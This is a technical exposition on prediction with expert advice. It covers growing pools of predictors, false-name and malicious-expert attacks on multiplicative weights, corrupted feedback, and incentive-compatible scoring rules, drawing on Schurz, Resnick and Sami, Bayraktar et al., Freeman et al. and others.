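The guarantees for regret weighting assume that the pool of predictors is fixed from the start, so they give no reason to expect that the forecaster will keep up with a method invented later. In practice, new analysts set up in business and scientists keep inventing methods. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that Schurz's theorems cover only a fixed, finite pool. *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg 2022), a different paper from the similarly titled one discussed earlier, argues that Schurz's justification needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool.

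A pool of predictors can be finite at every moment and still keep growing, so Schurz's first point, that human cognitive resources are finite, doesn't answer Sterkenburg. Schurz's fuller reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to growing pools. The main difficulty is comparing a newcomer with predictors that have been there from the start, because the rounds it missed may have been unusually hard or easy. Schurz credits the newcomer with the forecaster's own success in those rounds, so the forecaster's regret toward it starts at zero.

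This method comes from Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk, and Mourtada and Maillard call it the "abstention trick". The forecaster acts as if each absent predictor had forecast whatever the forecaster itself announced. The announcement is an average that includes these assumed forecasts, but adding a value equal to the average doesn't change it, so the forecaster can average only the predictors that are present.

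If the pool has m(n) predictors after n rounds, Schurz's bound on the average regret is 1.77 √(ln m(n)/n). This gap in success rates therefore shrinks to zero if the logarithm of m(n) grows more slowly than n. Schurz states the condition as m(n)/eⁿ tending to zero, which isn't strict enough. A pool that doubles every round satisfies it, because 2ⁿ grows more slowly than eⁿ. But after 100 rounds, 2¹⁰⁰ newcomers would join such a pool at once, enough for one of them to predict all of the next 100 yes-or-no events correctly, whatever happens. If every outcome is the one farther from the forecast, the forecaster loses at least 50 points in those rounds. Its average regret after 200 rounds is then at least 0.25, and newcomers can repeat this between rounds 200 and 400, and so on.

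Few real pools double every day, so the theorem answers Arnold's and Sterkenburg's objection in most cases of practical interest. The guarantee is weak for recent newcomers, though, because it averages over all rounds, including those before they joined, for which their success is only borrowed. With 100 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows a total regret of 380 points, so a newcomer that arrived 1,000 rounds ago could have beaten the forecaster by 0.38 points in every round since.

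Mourtada and Maillard bound the regret toward each newcomer from when it joins. If a predictor joins alone after 9,000 of the 10,000 rounds, the forecaster's total regret toward it under squared loss is at most 23 points, or 0.023 per round over the remaining 1,000 rounds.

### Coming back under a new name

A forecaster that starts every newcomer with zero regret also resets the regret of an old predictor that returns under a new name. Suppose the forecaster uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.136, the rate for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds. A predictor that is 100 points behind the forecaster can then multiply its weight by about 800,000 by rejoining under a new name.

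A predictor that has done better than the forecaster would lose weight by returning under a new name, so only predictors with bad records gain from it. If new names are easy to get, newcomers will therefore be worse on average than the forecaster assumes.

Simple regret weighting is less vulnerable to liars that return under new names, because it gives a predictor zero weight when the forecaster has zero regret toward it. A liar with a new name no longer has to make up its old losses, but it must still do better than the forecaster before it has any influence.

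Exponential weights limit the damage from false names. Suppose the pool contains ten honest predictors that are never wrong, and in each of 1,000 rounds a new liar joins, is wrong by a full point and disappears. The first liar has 1/11 of the weight, so the forecaster loses 0.09 points. The forecaster is then behind the honest predictors, which raises their weights relative to the next liar's. By the end, each new liar has less than 1% of the weight, and the forecaster has lost only about 20 points in total. With simple weights, the forecaster would lose 0.09 points in the first round, when it has to use a plain average, and nothing after that.

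The regret bounds also cover cleverer liars. Every name counts as a separate predictor in them, so if a pool grows from 10 to 1,010 names over 1,000 rounds, the bound for exponential weights rises from 34 to 59. The bound for simple weights rises from 100 to 1,005, which guarantees nothing over 1,000 rounds. Simple weighting does well against liars that never earn any trust, but its bound doesn't rule out heavy losses to many that do.

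A deceptive predictor can earn trust by copying a reliable one. If it joins at the start under 100 false names and repeats B's forecasts under each name for a year, each name has the same record as B, and together they have 100 times B's weight. If the copies then start losing 1 point per round while B loses 0.3, B needs 48 rounds to match their combined weight, at the same learning rate of 0.136.

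Mourtada and Maillard reduce the influence of false names by giving predictors smaller starting weights the later they join. Predictors that join in round t split a starting weight of 1/t, so someone who creates 1,000 names at once gets no more initial influence than someone who creates one. When the 1,000 liars join one at a time, this method cuts the forecaster's loss from about 20 points to about 4.

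For squared loss, the forecaster's regret toward any of ten founding predictors is at most 8.7 points after 1,000 rounds, no matter how many names join later. This protection weakens the guarantee for honest predictors that join late. If one joins in round 500 together with 99 false names, the regret toward it over the remaining rounds can be as high as 26 points, because the forecaster takes longer to rely on it.

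### Limiting unearned influence

Online shops and film sites face the problem of false names every day. They recommend products to a user on the basis of other people's ratings, and a seller can create fake accounts to praise its own goods. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose a method called the *influence limiter*, which measures how much each rater has actually improved the recommendations. In the terms of the prediction game, it works as follows:

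1. The predictors report one after another, and the forecaster adjusts its forecast after each report.
2. After the event, the forecaster works out how much each adjustment increased or reduced its loss.
3. Each predictor has an allowance, which consists of a small starting amount plus the total improvement it has made so far, minus any harm.
4. The forecaster scales down each predictor's next adjustment so that, at worst, it increases the loss by no more than the predictor's allowance.

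No predictor can therefore do more net harm than its starting amount. If the forecaster wants to lose at most c points to N false names, it can give each predictor a starting amount of c/N. An attacker who has to pay for each name will stop creating them once a name costs more than the damage it can do is worth.

Suppose the forecaster wants to limit the damage from 1,000 false names to 10 points, and so gives each predictor a starting allowance of 0.01. The forecaster can apply the limit by multiplying the change a predictor suggests by that predictor's allowance. If the forecast is 0.5 and a new predictor predicts 0.9, the forecaster moves 1% of the way, to 0.504. With absolute loss, the allowance then rises to 0.014 if the event happens and falls to 0.006 if it doesn't.

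If the predictor always says 0.9 or 0.1 and the forecast before its report is always 0.5, each correct call multiplies its allowance by 1.4 and each wrong one by 0.6. A predictor that is always right has full influence after 14 rounds. One that is right 70% of the time needs about 56 rounds on average. To withstand 10,000 names instead of 1,000, the forecaster would have to start each predictor with an allowance of 0.001, which would raise these waiting times to 21 and about 84 rounds.

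Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of ln(N/c) information in total from each honest predictor. They also prove that any method with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard about this much, because an attacker's false names can guess at random. If 1,024 names answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one will get them all right. A forecaster that fully trusts anyone with ten right answers in a row is therefore likely to trust a guesser. The more names the attacker has, the longer the record the forecaster must see before fully trusting anyone.

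If the number of names is unlimited, no waiting time is long enough, and a forecaster can guarantee protection only by ignoring every predictor. The founders in Mourtada and Maillard's scheme are an exception only because they joined before the false names did. An honest predictor that joins in the same round as many false names lacks this advantage.

The limiter also removes the benefit of copying. Once B has reported and the forecaster has adjusted its forecast, a predictor that repeats B's advice under a false name changes the forecast little and earns little. This depends on the order of the reports, because a copier that learns B's advice in advance and reports first will get the credit.

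But the limiter, which caps the harm from new names, doesn't stop a predictor from turning late. If newsletter A improved the investor's results by 100 points before the sale, it has an allowance of about 100 points, and the promoter who buys it can use all of that allowance.

Resnick and Sami count only the immediate effect of each report, so their guarantee doesn't cover a predictor that distorts the forecast to make later, honest reports do harm. They consider this a particular danger in recommender systems, where attackers can often work out how the system will combine ratings.

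Kutty and Sami (2011) allow for such delayed attacks in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*. For a mixture of honest predictors and attackers, they claim a bound on regret relative to an ideal forecaster that knows which predictors are honest. Their assumptions are stronger than those behind regret weighting. Honest predictors must report random samples from the same distribution as the event, and attackers can't know future honest reports, which excludes clairvoyants. They claim the bound only if the forecaster learns the distribution's true parameters after each event. An investor never learns these, because he sees whether a share rose but not how likely it was to rise.

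## How much damage a predictor bent on sabotage can do

The promoter who bought newsletter A lied every day, which ruined the newsletter's reputation as fast as possible. A malicious predictor that plans ahead may do more harm by sometimes telling the truth. *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice* (Truong and Kiyavash, 2013) treats when to lie as a decision problem that a computer can solve, and later papers use much the same model.

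### One honest predictor and one malicious one

Two predictors answer yes-or-no questions. The honest one is right with probability μ in each round, independently of everything else. The malicious one knows the coming event, the value of μ and the whole record. The forecaster uses *multiplicative weights*, which is exponential weighting with a constant learning rate η. Each time a predictor is wrong, the forecaster multiplies that predictor's weight by e^(−η). The forecaster announces the weighted average of the two forecasts, and its loss is the absolute error of that average.

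If p is the malicious predictor's share of the total weight, each round has four possible results:

| Malicious predictor | Honest predictor | Forecaster's loss | Malicious predictor's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | p | Lower |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Unchanged |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Unchanged |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − p | Higher |

A lie raises the forecaster's expected loss in that round by exactly p, the malicious predictor's share of the weight. Suppose the honest predictor is a weather service that is right on 70% of days, and both predictors have equal weight. The forecaster's expected loss is then 0.65 if the malicious predictor lies and 0.15 if it tells the truth. But if the service is right, lying also lowers the malicious predictor's share, which reduces the harm it can do later.

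If the malicious predictor lies every day, no weighting of the two forecasts can bring the average loss below the service's own 0.3 a day, because averaging a forecast with a lie never improves it. The damage is therefore whatever the forecaster loses beyond that.

### When lying every round is best

The best attack depends on the loss function. Under *logarithmic loss*, a forecast loses −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Truong (2018), in *Learning from Expert Advice Framework*, proves that a malicious predictor should then lie in every round, however many honest predictors there are. (To keep losses finite, predictors have to announce probabilities such as 1% or 99% instead of 0 or 1.)

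In this version of the model, a predictor that tells the truth can only help the forecaster. After each event, the forecaster multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the event. The forecaster's own probability for the event equals the new sum of the weights divided by the old sum. If m predictors start with a weight of 1 each, the product of these ratios over all rounds is the final sum divided by m, so the forecaster's total loss is ln m minus the logarithm of the final sum. Telling the truth can only increase the final sum, which reduces the loss.

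The same calculation limits the damage, because the final sum is at least the honest predictor's weight. With two predictors, the forecaster therefore loses at most ln 2, or about 0.69 points, more than the honest predictor over the whole game. A weather service that always forecasts 1% or 99% and is right on 70% of days loses about 1.39 points a day, so sabotage can add at most about half of that service's average daily loss over the whole game.

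The best attack is different under absolute loss. Truong calculated it for 18 rounds against an honest predictor that is right 70% of the time. The malicious predictor tells the truth while its share of the weight is below a threshold and lies while its share is above it. The threshold falls as the end approaches, and in the last round the malicious predictor always lies, because there are no later rounds in which to use its weight. Truong proves that a threshold strategy is optimal for two predictors if later losses count for less than earlier ones.

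### Attacks planned in advance

How much damage a malicious predictor can do depends heavily on whether it can react to events during the game. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) compares an *offline* attacker, which decides before the first round when it will lie, with an *online* attacker, which decides each round after seeing the record so far.

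For offline attackers under absolute loss, lying every round is provably nearly optimal. The best fixed plan causes the forecaster at most 1 + O(√(ln n / n)) times as much total loss as always lying does, a factor that approaches 1 as the number of rounds n grows. With a learning rate of 0.5, a predictor that always lies loses influence so fast that it adds only about 1.65 points to the forecaster's total loss, even over infinitely many rounds.

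A fixed plan can add somewhat more loss by mixing in some truths. Against the 70% service, Etesami and colleagues suggest repeating three lies and seven truths for the first half of the game, then always lying in the second half. In their simulations, such plans did more damage than constant lying in long games and came close to the best fixed plan in games of 10 to 26 rounds. But the attacker can't foresee when the honest predictor will be wrong, so the attacker's share drifts at random and is often too small for a lie to matter or too large for another truth to be useful. The added loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

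Multiplicative weights seems robust to sabotage, because naive and clever offline attackers both leave the forecaster with an average loss close to 0.3, which is what it would have had by following the honest predictor alone. Etesami and colleagues conclude instead that the algorithm is not very robust, since a naive liar is nearly as harmful as a clever one.

### Why a malicious predictor sometimes tells the truth

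An online attacker can do lasting damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, prove this with a simple attack that alternates between two levels of trust. With equal starting weights and a learning rate of 0.5, it works as follows:

1. While its share is 0.5, the malicious predictor lies. As soon as the weather service is right on one of these days, the forecaster loses 0.5 points more than the service, and the malicious predictor's share falls to 0.378.
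2. While its share is 0.378, it tells the truth. As soon as the service is wrong, the forecaster loses 0.378 points less than the service, and the share returns to 0.5.

The forecaster loses 0.5 − 0.378 = 0.122 points per cycle. The malicious predictor has to win back every share it loses, but it still does more harm than good because its share is low when it helps the forecaster and high when it hurts the forecaster.

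The first step takes 1.43 days on average and the second 3.33, so 10,000 days contain about 2,100 cycles and the damage is about 257 points. This raises the forecaster's average loss from 0.300 to 0.326. The malicious predictor lies on only 30% of days, so its success rate is 70%, the same as the service's, and nobody could identify it by comparing success rates.

In general, the attack adds μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g) per round, where ρ is the share at which the malicious predictor lies and g is its lower share after a successful lie. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, no attack can push the average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.51 here.

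With equal starting weights, the simple attack is the best possible in the long run. The malicious predictor's share of the weight depends only on how many more disagreements with the service it has lost than won. It loses a disagreement when it lies and the service is right, and wins one when it tells the truth and the service is wrong. At this learning rate, the forecaster loses at most 0.122 points for each lost disagreement that the predictor later offsets with a win. The predictor can offset at most 0.21 losses a day on average, which it does by lying on 30% of days. Losses that it never offsets add at most 1.65 points of damage over the whole game.

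Finding the exact best attack for a given number of rounds takes more work, but Etesami and colleagues show that the computing time grows only with the cube of that number. A malicious predictor that doesn't know the outcomes is much weaker. Etesami and colleagues argue that when events are arbitrary, it can do no better than toss a coin each round.

### Fixed and falling learning rates

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". This is consistent with the regret bound for exponential weighting, which holds for any m predictors, because Bayraktar and colleagues keep the learning rate η constant while the number of rounds n grows without limit. The bound, (ln m)/η + ηn/8, then grows too.

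The table shows this for two predictors and 10,000 rounds. The last column is for the 70% weather service and follows from the argument about lost and won disagreements.

| Learning rate | Bound on regret | Most that any attack can add to the service's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 626 | 259 |
| 0.0235 (tuned to 10,000 rounds) | 59 | 42 |

A rate of 0.5 would suit a game of about 22 rounds. In a game of 10,000, it lets the malicious predictor win back too much trust with a single right answer. At the tuned rate, one disagreement moves that predictor's share only from 0.5 to 0.494, so the forecaster loses 0.006 points per cycle instead of 0.122.

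A constant rate is a weakness here only because of the loss function. With squared loss and a constant rate of ½, the total damage is at most 2 ln 2, about 1.39 points, however long the game lasts.

When the length of the game is unknown, Bayraktar and colleagues use a learning rate that falls over time, equal to √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. They call this adaptive version asymptotically optimal because its average loss approaches 1 − μ, the honest predictor's average loss. Their proof applies a standard regret theorem, which limits the damage to about 118 points after 10,000 rounds.

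As the forecaster lowers the rate, the theorem requires it to recalculate every weight each day from the predictors' total losses, using that day's rate for the whole record. The claim of optimality is false for the formula printed in the paper, which multiplies yesterday's weight by a factor based on the current rate, so early rounds keep the high rates they had at the time.

Suppose the malicious predictor tells the truth for 4,900 days and then lies for 5,100. Under the printed formula, the early truths count for so much more than the later lies that the forecaster keeps trusting the liar almost until day 10,000. The forecaster loses about 5,000 points, compared with the service's 3,000. If it instead recalculates every weight at the current rate, it abandons the liar after about 2,100 days of lies. By then both predictors have lost about 2,100 points, so the forecaster loses about 3,000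 in total, the same as the service.

### What low regret leaves out

Even a well-tuned forecaster gains nothing from having a malicious predictor that knows every outcome. Low regret means doing about as well as the better of the two predictors, and the malicious one can make sure its record is no better than the service's.

If the malicious predictor lied every day, the forecaster could predict perfectly by reversing its answers. The predictor can prevent this by lying on between 30% and 70% of days, since neither its answers nor their reversal then beat the service.

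Adding more honest predictors doesn't necessarily help either. Etesami and colleagues simulated four equally accurate honest predictors and one malicious one. They found that the forecaster's loss was very close to its loss when the four were replaced by a single honest predictor with their combined weight. Regret measures the forecaster against individual predictors, not against the best combination of them. If three services are independently right on 70% of days, a majority vote is right on 78%, but a forecaster with low regret may still lose 0.3 a day.

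### When someone falsifies the record

In all these attacks, the forecaster learns who was right. Amir, Attias and colleagues, in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), study what happens if someone tampers with the results. Each predictor's losses are random with a fixed average, and the best predictor's average is lower than any other's by at least Δ. After each round, an adversary may alter the losses the forecaster sees, but the forecaster still incurs the true ones. The amount of corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any predictor's loss in that round.

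If the forecaster knows the gap, it can use multiplicative weights with a rate of Δ/2, and its expected regret is then at most

4 ln m / Δ + 4C.

Amir and colleagues call this constant regret because it doesn't depend on the number of rounds, though it grows with the corruption, C. Regret is measured against the predictor with the lowest true average loss, not the one that looks best in the falsified record. For two weather services that are right on 70% and 60% of days, the gap is 0.1 and the bound is 28 + 4C.

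This constant bound is useful mainly in long games. Falsifying the record can change the forecaster's regret by at most 2C, so the usual bound becomes √(n ln m / 2) + 2C, which doesn't require constant accuracies. If C is 50, that is 159 points after 10,000 rounds and 689 after a million, while the constant bound is 228 in both cases.

The corruption term is the same whatever the gap, because a smaller gap makes a false lead last longer but reduces the daily loss from following the wrong service. With a gap of 0.1 points a day between the two services, a false lead of 50 points takes 500 days to disappear, and following the wrong one loses 0.1 points a day, or 50 points in all. With a gap of 0.2, the lead takes 250 days to disappear and the loss is 0.2 points a day, which is also 50 points.

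No method can avoid a loss proportional to C. If the adversary hides all differences between two predictors for the first C rounds, the forecaster can only guess which is better. When one predictor is always right and the other always wrong, guessing loses C/2 points on average.

A forecaster that knows neither the gap nor the amount of corruption can use a falling learning rate. Amir and colleagues prove that its regret is still on the order of ln m / Δ + C, but the constants in their proof are so large that the bound guarantees nothing for the two services over 10,000 days. The result again holds only if the forecaster recalculates all the weights at the current rate. Suppose the adversary reports the better service as wrong and the worse one as right on each of the first 50 days. A forecaster that recalculates the weights recovers by about day 550, after losing about 55 points. One that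 keeps the high rates for the early days recovers only around day 5,020 and loses about 500. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, keeping the early rates did slightly better on clean records and much worse on falsified ones.

These results cover only limited tampering. Someone who swaps the two services' results on just over 5% of all days, choosing days when only the better service was right, can make the worse one look better forever. The forecaster then loses 0.1 points a day, and C grows along with its regret.

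### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends corruption budgets to other problems. For instance, *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) adds a corruption budget to a setting where the loss in a single round can be extremely large.

Corruption does more damage when the forecaster sees only the result of its own choice. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) deals with options described by d numerical features, such as the price and age of a product, and with an adversary that can adapt its tampering to the option chosen. The best achievable regret is of order d√n + dC, so each unit of corruption can add about ten times as much regret with ten features as with one. The previous best method for this case had the same second term, but its first term was √d times larger.

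Other papers consider a learner that tries to infer an expert's values from the expert's choices. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) defines C as the number of rounds in which the expert's choice wasn't the best by the expert's own standards. The learner's regret measured against the choices it saw differs by at most about C from its regret measured against the truly best choices. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) proves a regret bound of 14dR + 6C for any number of rounds, where R measures the scale of the problem. This bound counts only losses in rounds with honest feedback. It also requires the learner to know an upper limit on C in advance, and someone facing an unknown liar usually doesn't know one.

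A learner that assumes an expert is honest can do worse than if it had never consulted the expert. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested learners on data from two kinds of bad expert. One kind made mistakes at random, and at worst its data didn't help. The other made choices that would have been best in a different world. When it did this often enough, the learners came to believe they were in that world, and their regret rose above that of learners with no expert data.

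## Scoring predictors so that honesty pays

A strategic predictor lies only to gain weight, so the forecaster can make it honest by changing the scoring. Under absolute loss, the predictor from the first section that thinks rain is 70% likely does best by claiming that rain is certain, which gives it an expected loss of 0.30 instead of 0.42. Under squared loss, it does best by reporting what it believes. A report of 0.7 loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, or 0.21 on average, while a report of 1 loses 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, or 0.30 on average.

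A loss function is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a lower expected loss than the predictor's true belief. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Under squared loss, a predictor that believes an event has probability b and reports p expects to lose b(1 − b) + (p − b)². Its report affects only the second term, which is zero only if p equals b, so squared loss is strictly proper. Logarithmic loss is too. Under absolute loss, the predictor expects to lose b + p(1 − 2b). This is linear in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless b is exactly ½.

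Exaggeration hides information that the forecaster needs. Suppose one predictor believes rain is 49% likely, another is certain of it, and both have equal weight. Their honest reports would average 0.745, but under absolute loss they report 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

### When a weight update rewards honesty

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies predictors that want the highest possible expected weight in the next round. After each event, the forecaster multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the predictor's report and the outcome. An update is *incentive-compatible* if honesty is always a predictor's best strategy. A predictor can't change its current weight, so it chooses the report that maximises the expected factor. The update is therefore incentive-compatible exactly when the factor is itself a proper scoring rule (with high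 scores good instead of bad).

If the forecaster multiplies each predictor's weight by 1 − η × squared loss, where η is the learning rate, a predictor maximises its expected weight by reporting its true belief. Exponential weighting, which multiplies by exp(−η × loss), doesn't quite have this property, even with squared loss. At a learning rate of ½, a predictor that believes an event has probability 0.7 maximises its expected weight by reporting about 0.75. At a rate of 0.136, it reports about 0.71, so the distortion is small when the learning rate is low.

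### What honesty costs under absolute loss

The forecaster can't always choose its own loss function. For example, if a customs officer searches each lorry with a probability given by the weighted average of the predictions, the expected number of mistakes equals the absolute loss. The officer can still score the predictors by squared loss to keep them honest, but the predictor with the lowest squared loss may not have the lowest absolute loss.

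Suppose A, B and C honestly report 0, 1 and ½ in each of 800 rounds, and each event is whichever of 0 and 1 is further from the forecaster's average. A and B are each wrong in half the rounds, so all three predictors have an absolute loss of 400. But C's squared loss is 200, while A's and B's are 400. For the next 100 rounds, A reports 0, B reports ½, C reports 1, and every event is 0. C's squared loss rises to 300, which is still less than A's, so C keeps more weight than A and the forecaster's average stays above ½. The forecaster's absolute loss is therefore at least half a point in every round, or at least 450 in total, compared with A's 400. If both phases are longer in the same proportion, its regret is still at least 1/18 (about 0.056) per round.

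Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that something like this can happen under every incentive-compatible update and, given mild conditions, under updates that let predictors exaggerate. The table gives the forecaster's worst-case absolute loss in the long run, as a multiple of the loss of the best predictor's true beliefs.

| Forecaster | Honest predictors, standard update | Strategic predictors, standard update | Strategic predictors, best incentive-compatible update in the paper |
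|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer yes or no | 2 | At least 4 | At most 3.41 |
| May average or answer at random | 1 | More than 1 | At most 2.62 |

The 4 comes from the game in Cover's proof, in which the forecaster is always wrong and one of the two constant predictors is right at least half the time. Suppose those predictors are exaggerating, and that each one's true belief is only just on the wrong side of ½ when it is wrong and certain when it is right. That belief then loses about half a point in each round the predictor gets wrong and nothing in the others. The better predictor's beliefs therefore lose at most about a quarter of a point per round on average, while the forecaster loses a full point.

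These multiples are for the worst case. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten predictors that switched at random between being well and badly informed. After 10,000 rounds, forecasters using incentive-compatible updates had lost about 2% more than the best predictor. With the standard update and exaggerated reports, they had lost 15% to 20% more. After 200,000 rounds, the figures were 0.3% and 14%.

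In a review published by the conference, one referee of *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (NIPS 2017) argued that nobody should measure performance in a way that rewards dishonesty, which would rule out absolute loss. The paper's practical example was FiveThirtyEight, an American website that combined election polls and rated pollsters partly by their absolute error. As the referee pointed out, a poll result isn't a probability, and the website compared it with a vote share, not with a yes or a no. That second objection holds against the FiveThirtyEight example, but not against the customs officer, whose mistakes do add up to an absolute loss.

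### When only relative weight matters

The forecaster uses only each predictor's share of the total weight, so doubling every predictor's weight gives nobody more influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that predictors want to maximise their share. Under this assumption, the standard update no longer rewards honesty, even with squared loss.

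Suppose ten predictors have equal shares and the learning rate is ½. Nine are sure it will stay dry, and the tenth thinks rain is 50% likely. If it rains, the other nine lose half their weight, so any weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore does best by overstating the chance of rain and reporting about 0.62. The table shows its share in the next round under the standard update and under the *Weighted-Score Update*, which Freeman and colleagues propose as a replacement.

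| Update | Report | Share if it rains | Share if it stays dry | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 16.28% | 8.86% | 12.57% |
| Standard | 0.62 | 17.09% | 8.24% | 12.66% |
| Weighted-Score | 0.50 | 13.38% | 8.88% | 11.13% |
| Weighted-Score | 0.62 | 13.85% | 8.27% | 11.06% |

The Weighted-Score Update treats shares as money that predictors bet on their forecasts:

1. Give all predictors equal shares that add up to 1.
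2. In each round, take a fraction η of every predictor's share as its stake.
3. After the event, calculate each predictor's loss with a proper loss function, and the average of these losses weighted by the shares.
4. Pay each predictor its stake multiplied by (1 − its own loss + the average loss).
5. Add this payment to the part of the share that the predictor didn't stake.

A predictor's share is thus multiplied by 1 − η × (its loss − the average loss). The payments always add up to the stakes, so the forecaster never has to rescale the shares, the step that distorted the incentives. A predictor with share s loses ηs(1 − s) of its share for each point of its own loss, whatever the event and its rivals' reports. It therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss. The forecaster stakes only a fraction of each share because a predictor that staked everything could lose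 nearly all its influence in one bad round and take a long time to recover.

The regret bound follows because no share can exceed 1. The best of m predictors starts with a share of 1/m and ends with 1/m multiplied by all its factors. Taking logarithms gives a regret of at most (ln m)/η + ηn after n rounds. With η = √(ln m / n), the bound is 2√(n ln m). Predictors that seek weight report honestly, so the bound also holds against the best predictor's true beliefs.

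For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 96 points, compared with 34 for exponential weights. The difference is much larger under squared loss, where exponential weights guarantee regret of at most 4.6 points however long the game lasts. Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule could come close to that 4.6-point bound.

When the forecaster sees only the result of the predictor it follows, their version of the update has a regret bound of about 1,380 points for three predictors and 2,500 rounds, compared with 238 for Exp3. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, have since reduced the regret to the order of √(mn), the best possible order even with honest predictors.

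### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which members of the public gave the probability that each team would win its American football games. Each season had 267 games. Only 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game in 2018–2019, and 375 of 15,140 did in 2019–2020. For each pool size, the researchers drew ten groups from the people with complete records and ran every rule 50 times on each group, using squared loss.

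The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the standard update, and exponential weighting did better than both. When the forecaster could see only the result of the person it followed, the incentive-compatible rule did slightly worse than Exp3, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between their regret bounds.

The test used the same forecasts for every rule, so it shows that the honest update loses little accuracy, but not whether it makes forecasters more honest. The forecasts themselves may not have been honest, since FiveThirtyEight ranked participants on a public leaderboard.

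### Choosing several predictors at once

Forecasting contests often reward more than one winner. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and gave them benefits such as paid conference travel. Sadeghi and Fazel's *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) extended the theory to a forecaster that picks k predictors in each round and receives the average of their scores.

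The forecaster could treat every possible group as a single predictor and apply the Weighted-Score Update. This keeps the predictors honest, but choosing five out of 100 means tracking about 75 million groups. Sadeghi and Fazel offer two faster methods.

One method is to add random noise to each predictor's total loss in every round and pick the k predictors with the lowest results. With bell-curve noise, a predictor far behind the leaders has almost no chance of being picked unless it catches up, so it does better by gambling on an extreme forecast. With Laplace noise, where extreme values are more common, a predictor's best report is always close to its belief, and the guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of rounds grows. When five predictors are chosen out of 20, the distance is at most 0.16 over a season of 284 games and 0.02 over 10,000 rounds. For five out of 100, it is at most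 0.26 over the season, which would allow a predictor that believes 0.7 to report 0.95.

The alternative is to run k copies of the Weighted-Score Update, each picking one predictor. This makes honesty exactly optimal, but increases the regret bound by a factor of about √k. The proof of honesty doesn't cover a forecaster that benefits if at least one of the chosen predictors is right. A simpler version keeps predictors honest in that case, but guarantees only about 63% of the best group's total benefit, minus a regret term.

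Sadeghi and Fazel tested both methods on the 2022–2023 football contest, in which 274 of 9,982 participants forecast all 284 games. They picked five people at a time from pools of 20 and 100. Regret per game shrank towards zero for both methods, and both did better than FiveThirtyEight's combined forecast. They imitated dishonesty under the noise method by randomly shifting each forecast by up to the guaranteed distance. Real exaggeration would lean in one direction, so it could do more harm than random shifts.

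### Predictors that look further ahead

So far, we have assumed that each predictor cares only about its weight in the next round. But if an analyst wants to win a prize at the end of the year, a proper scoring rule may not keep her honest. Suppose she is 0.1 points behind a rival before the last forecast, and both think rain is 70% likely. If both report 0.7, she is sure to lose. If she reports 0.5 and it stays dry, she loses 0.25 points and her rival loses 0.49, so she wins the prize. Giving a forecast she doesn't believe raises her chance of winning from zero to 30%.

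The Weighted-Score Update doesn't guarantee honesty from predictors that look ahead, although the gains from lying in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. Approximate honesty is easier to get, and Sadeghi and Fazel's noise method provides it for predictors with any mixture of future goals. They also report a 2021 result by Frongillo and colleagues that, under exponential weighting, a predictor's best report differs from its belief by an amount of order 1/√n.

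In 2020, Freeman and colleagues also proved that a lottery-based rule called ELF-X makes exact honesty the best strategy for predictors that look ahead, but they couldn't prove that its average regret shrinks to zero. The first rule with proofs of both followed in 2025. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, use a lottery of penalty points. Before each new round, the forecaster does the following:

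1. For every past round, pick one predictor at random.
2. Give that predictor a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ of its loss in that round.
3. Follow the predictor with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.
4. Discard all the points and draw them again before the next round.

A predictor's report affects only its own chance of a penalty point for that round, and that chance rises in proportion to its loss. At most one predictor gets a point per round, so if a predictor gets one, none of its rivals does, whatever the event was. It therefore has no reason to do what the tenth rain forecaster did and favour events in which its rivals do badly. Komiyama and colleagues prove that if several predictors can get points in the same round, honest reporting can fail to be the best strategy.

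The lottery wastes information because it uses only one predictor's result from each round. Its regret is of order √(mn) ln n, while regret of order √(n ln m) is achievable if predictors are honest anyway. Ignoring constants and the ln n factor, the lottery's regret is about twice as large with ten predictors and twelve times as large with 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues think a better proof would remove the ln n factor. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that no exactly honest rule can do better than √(mn).

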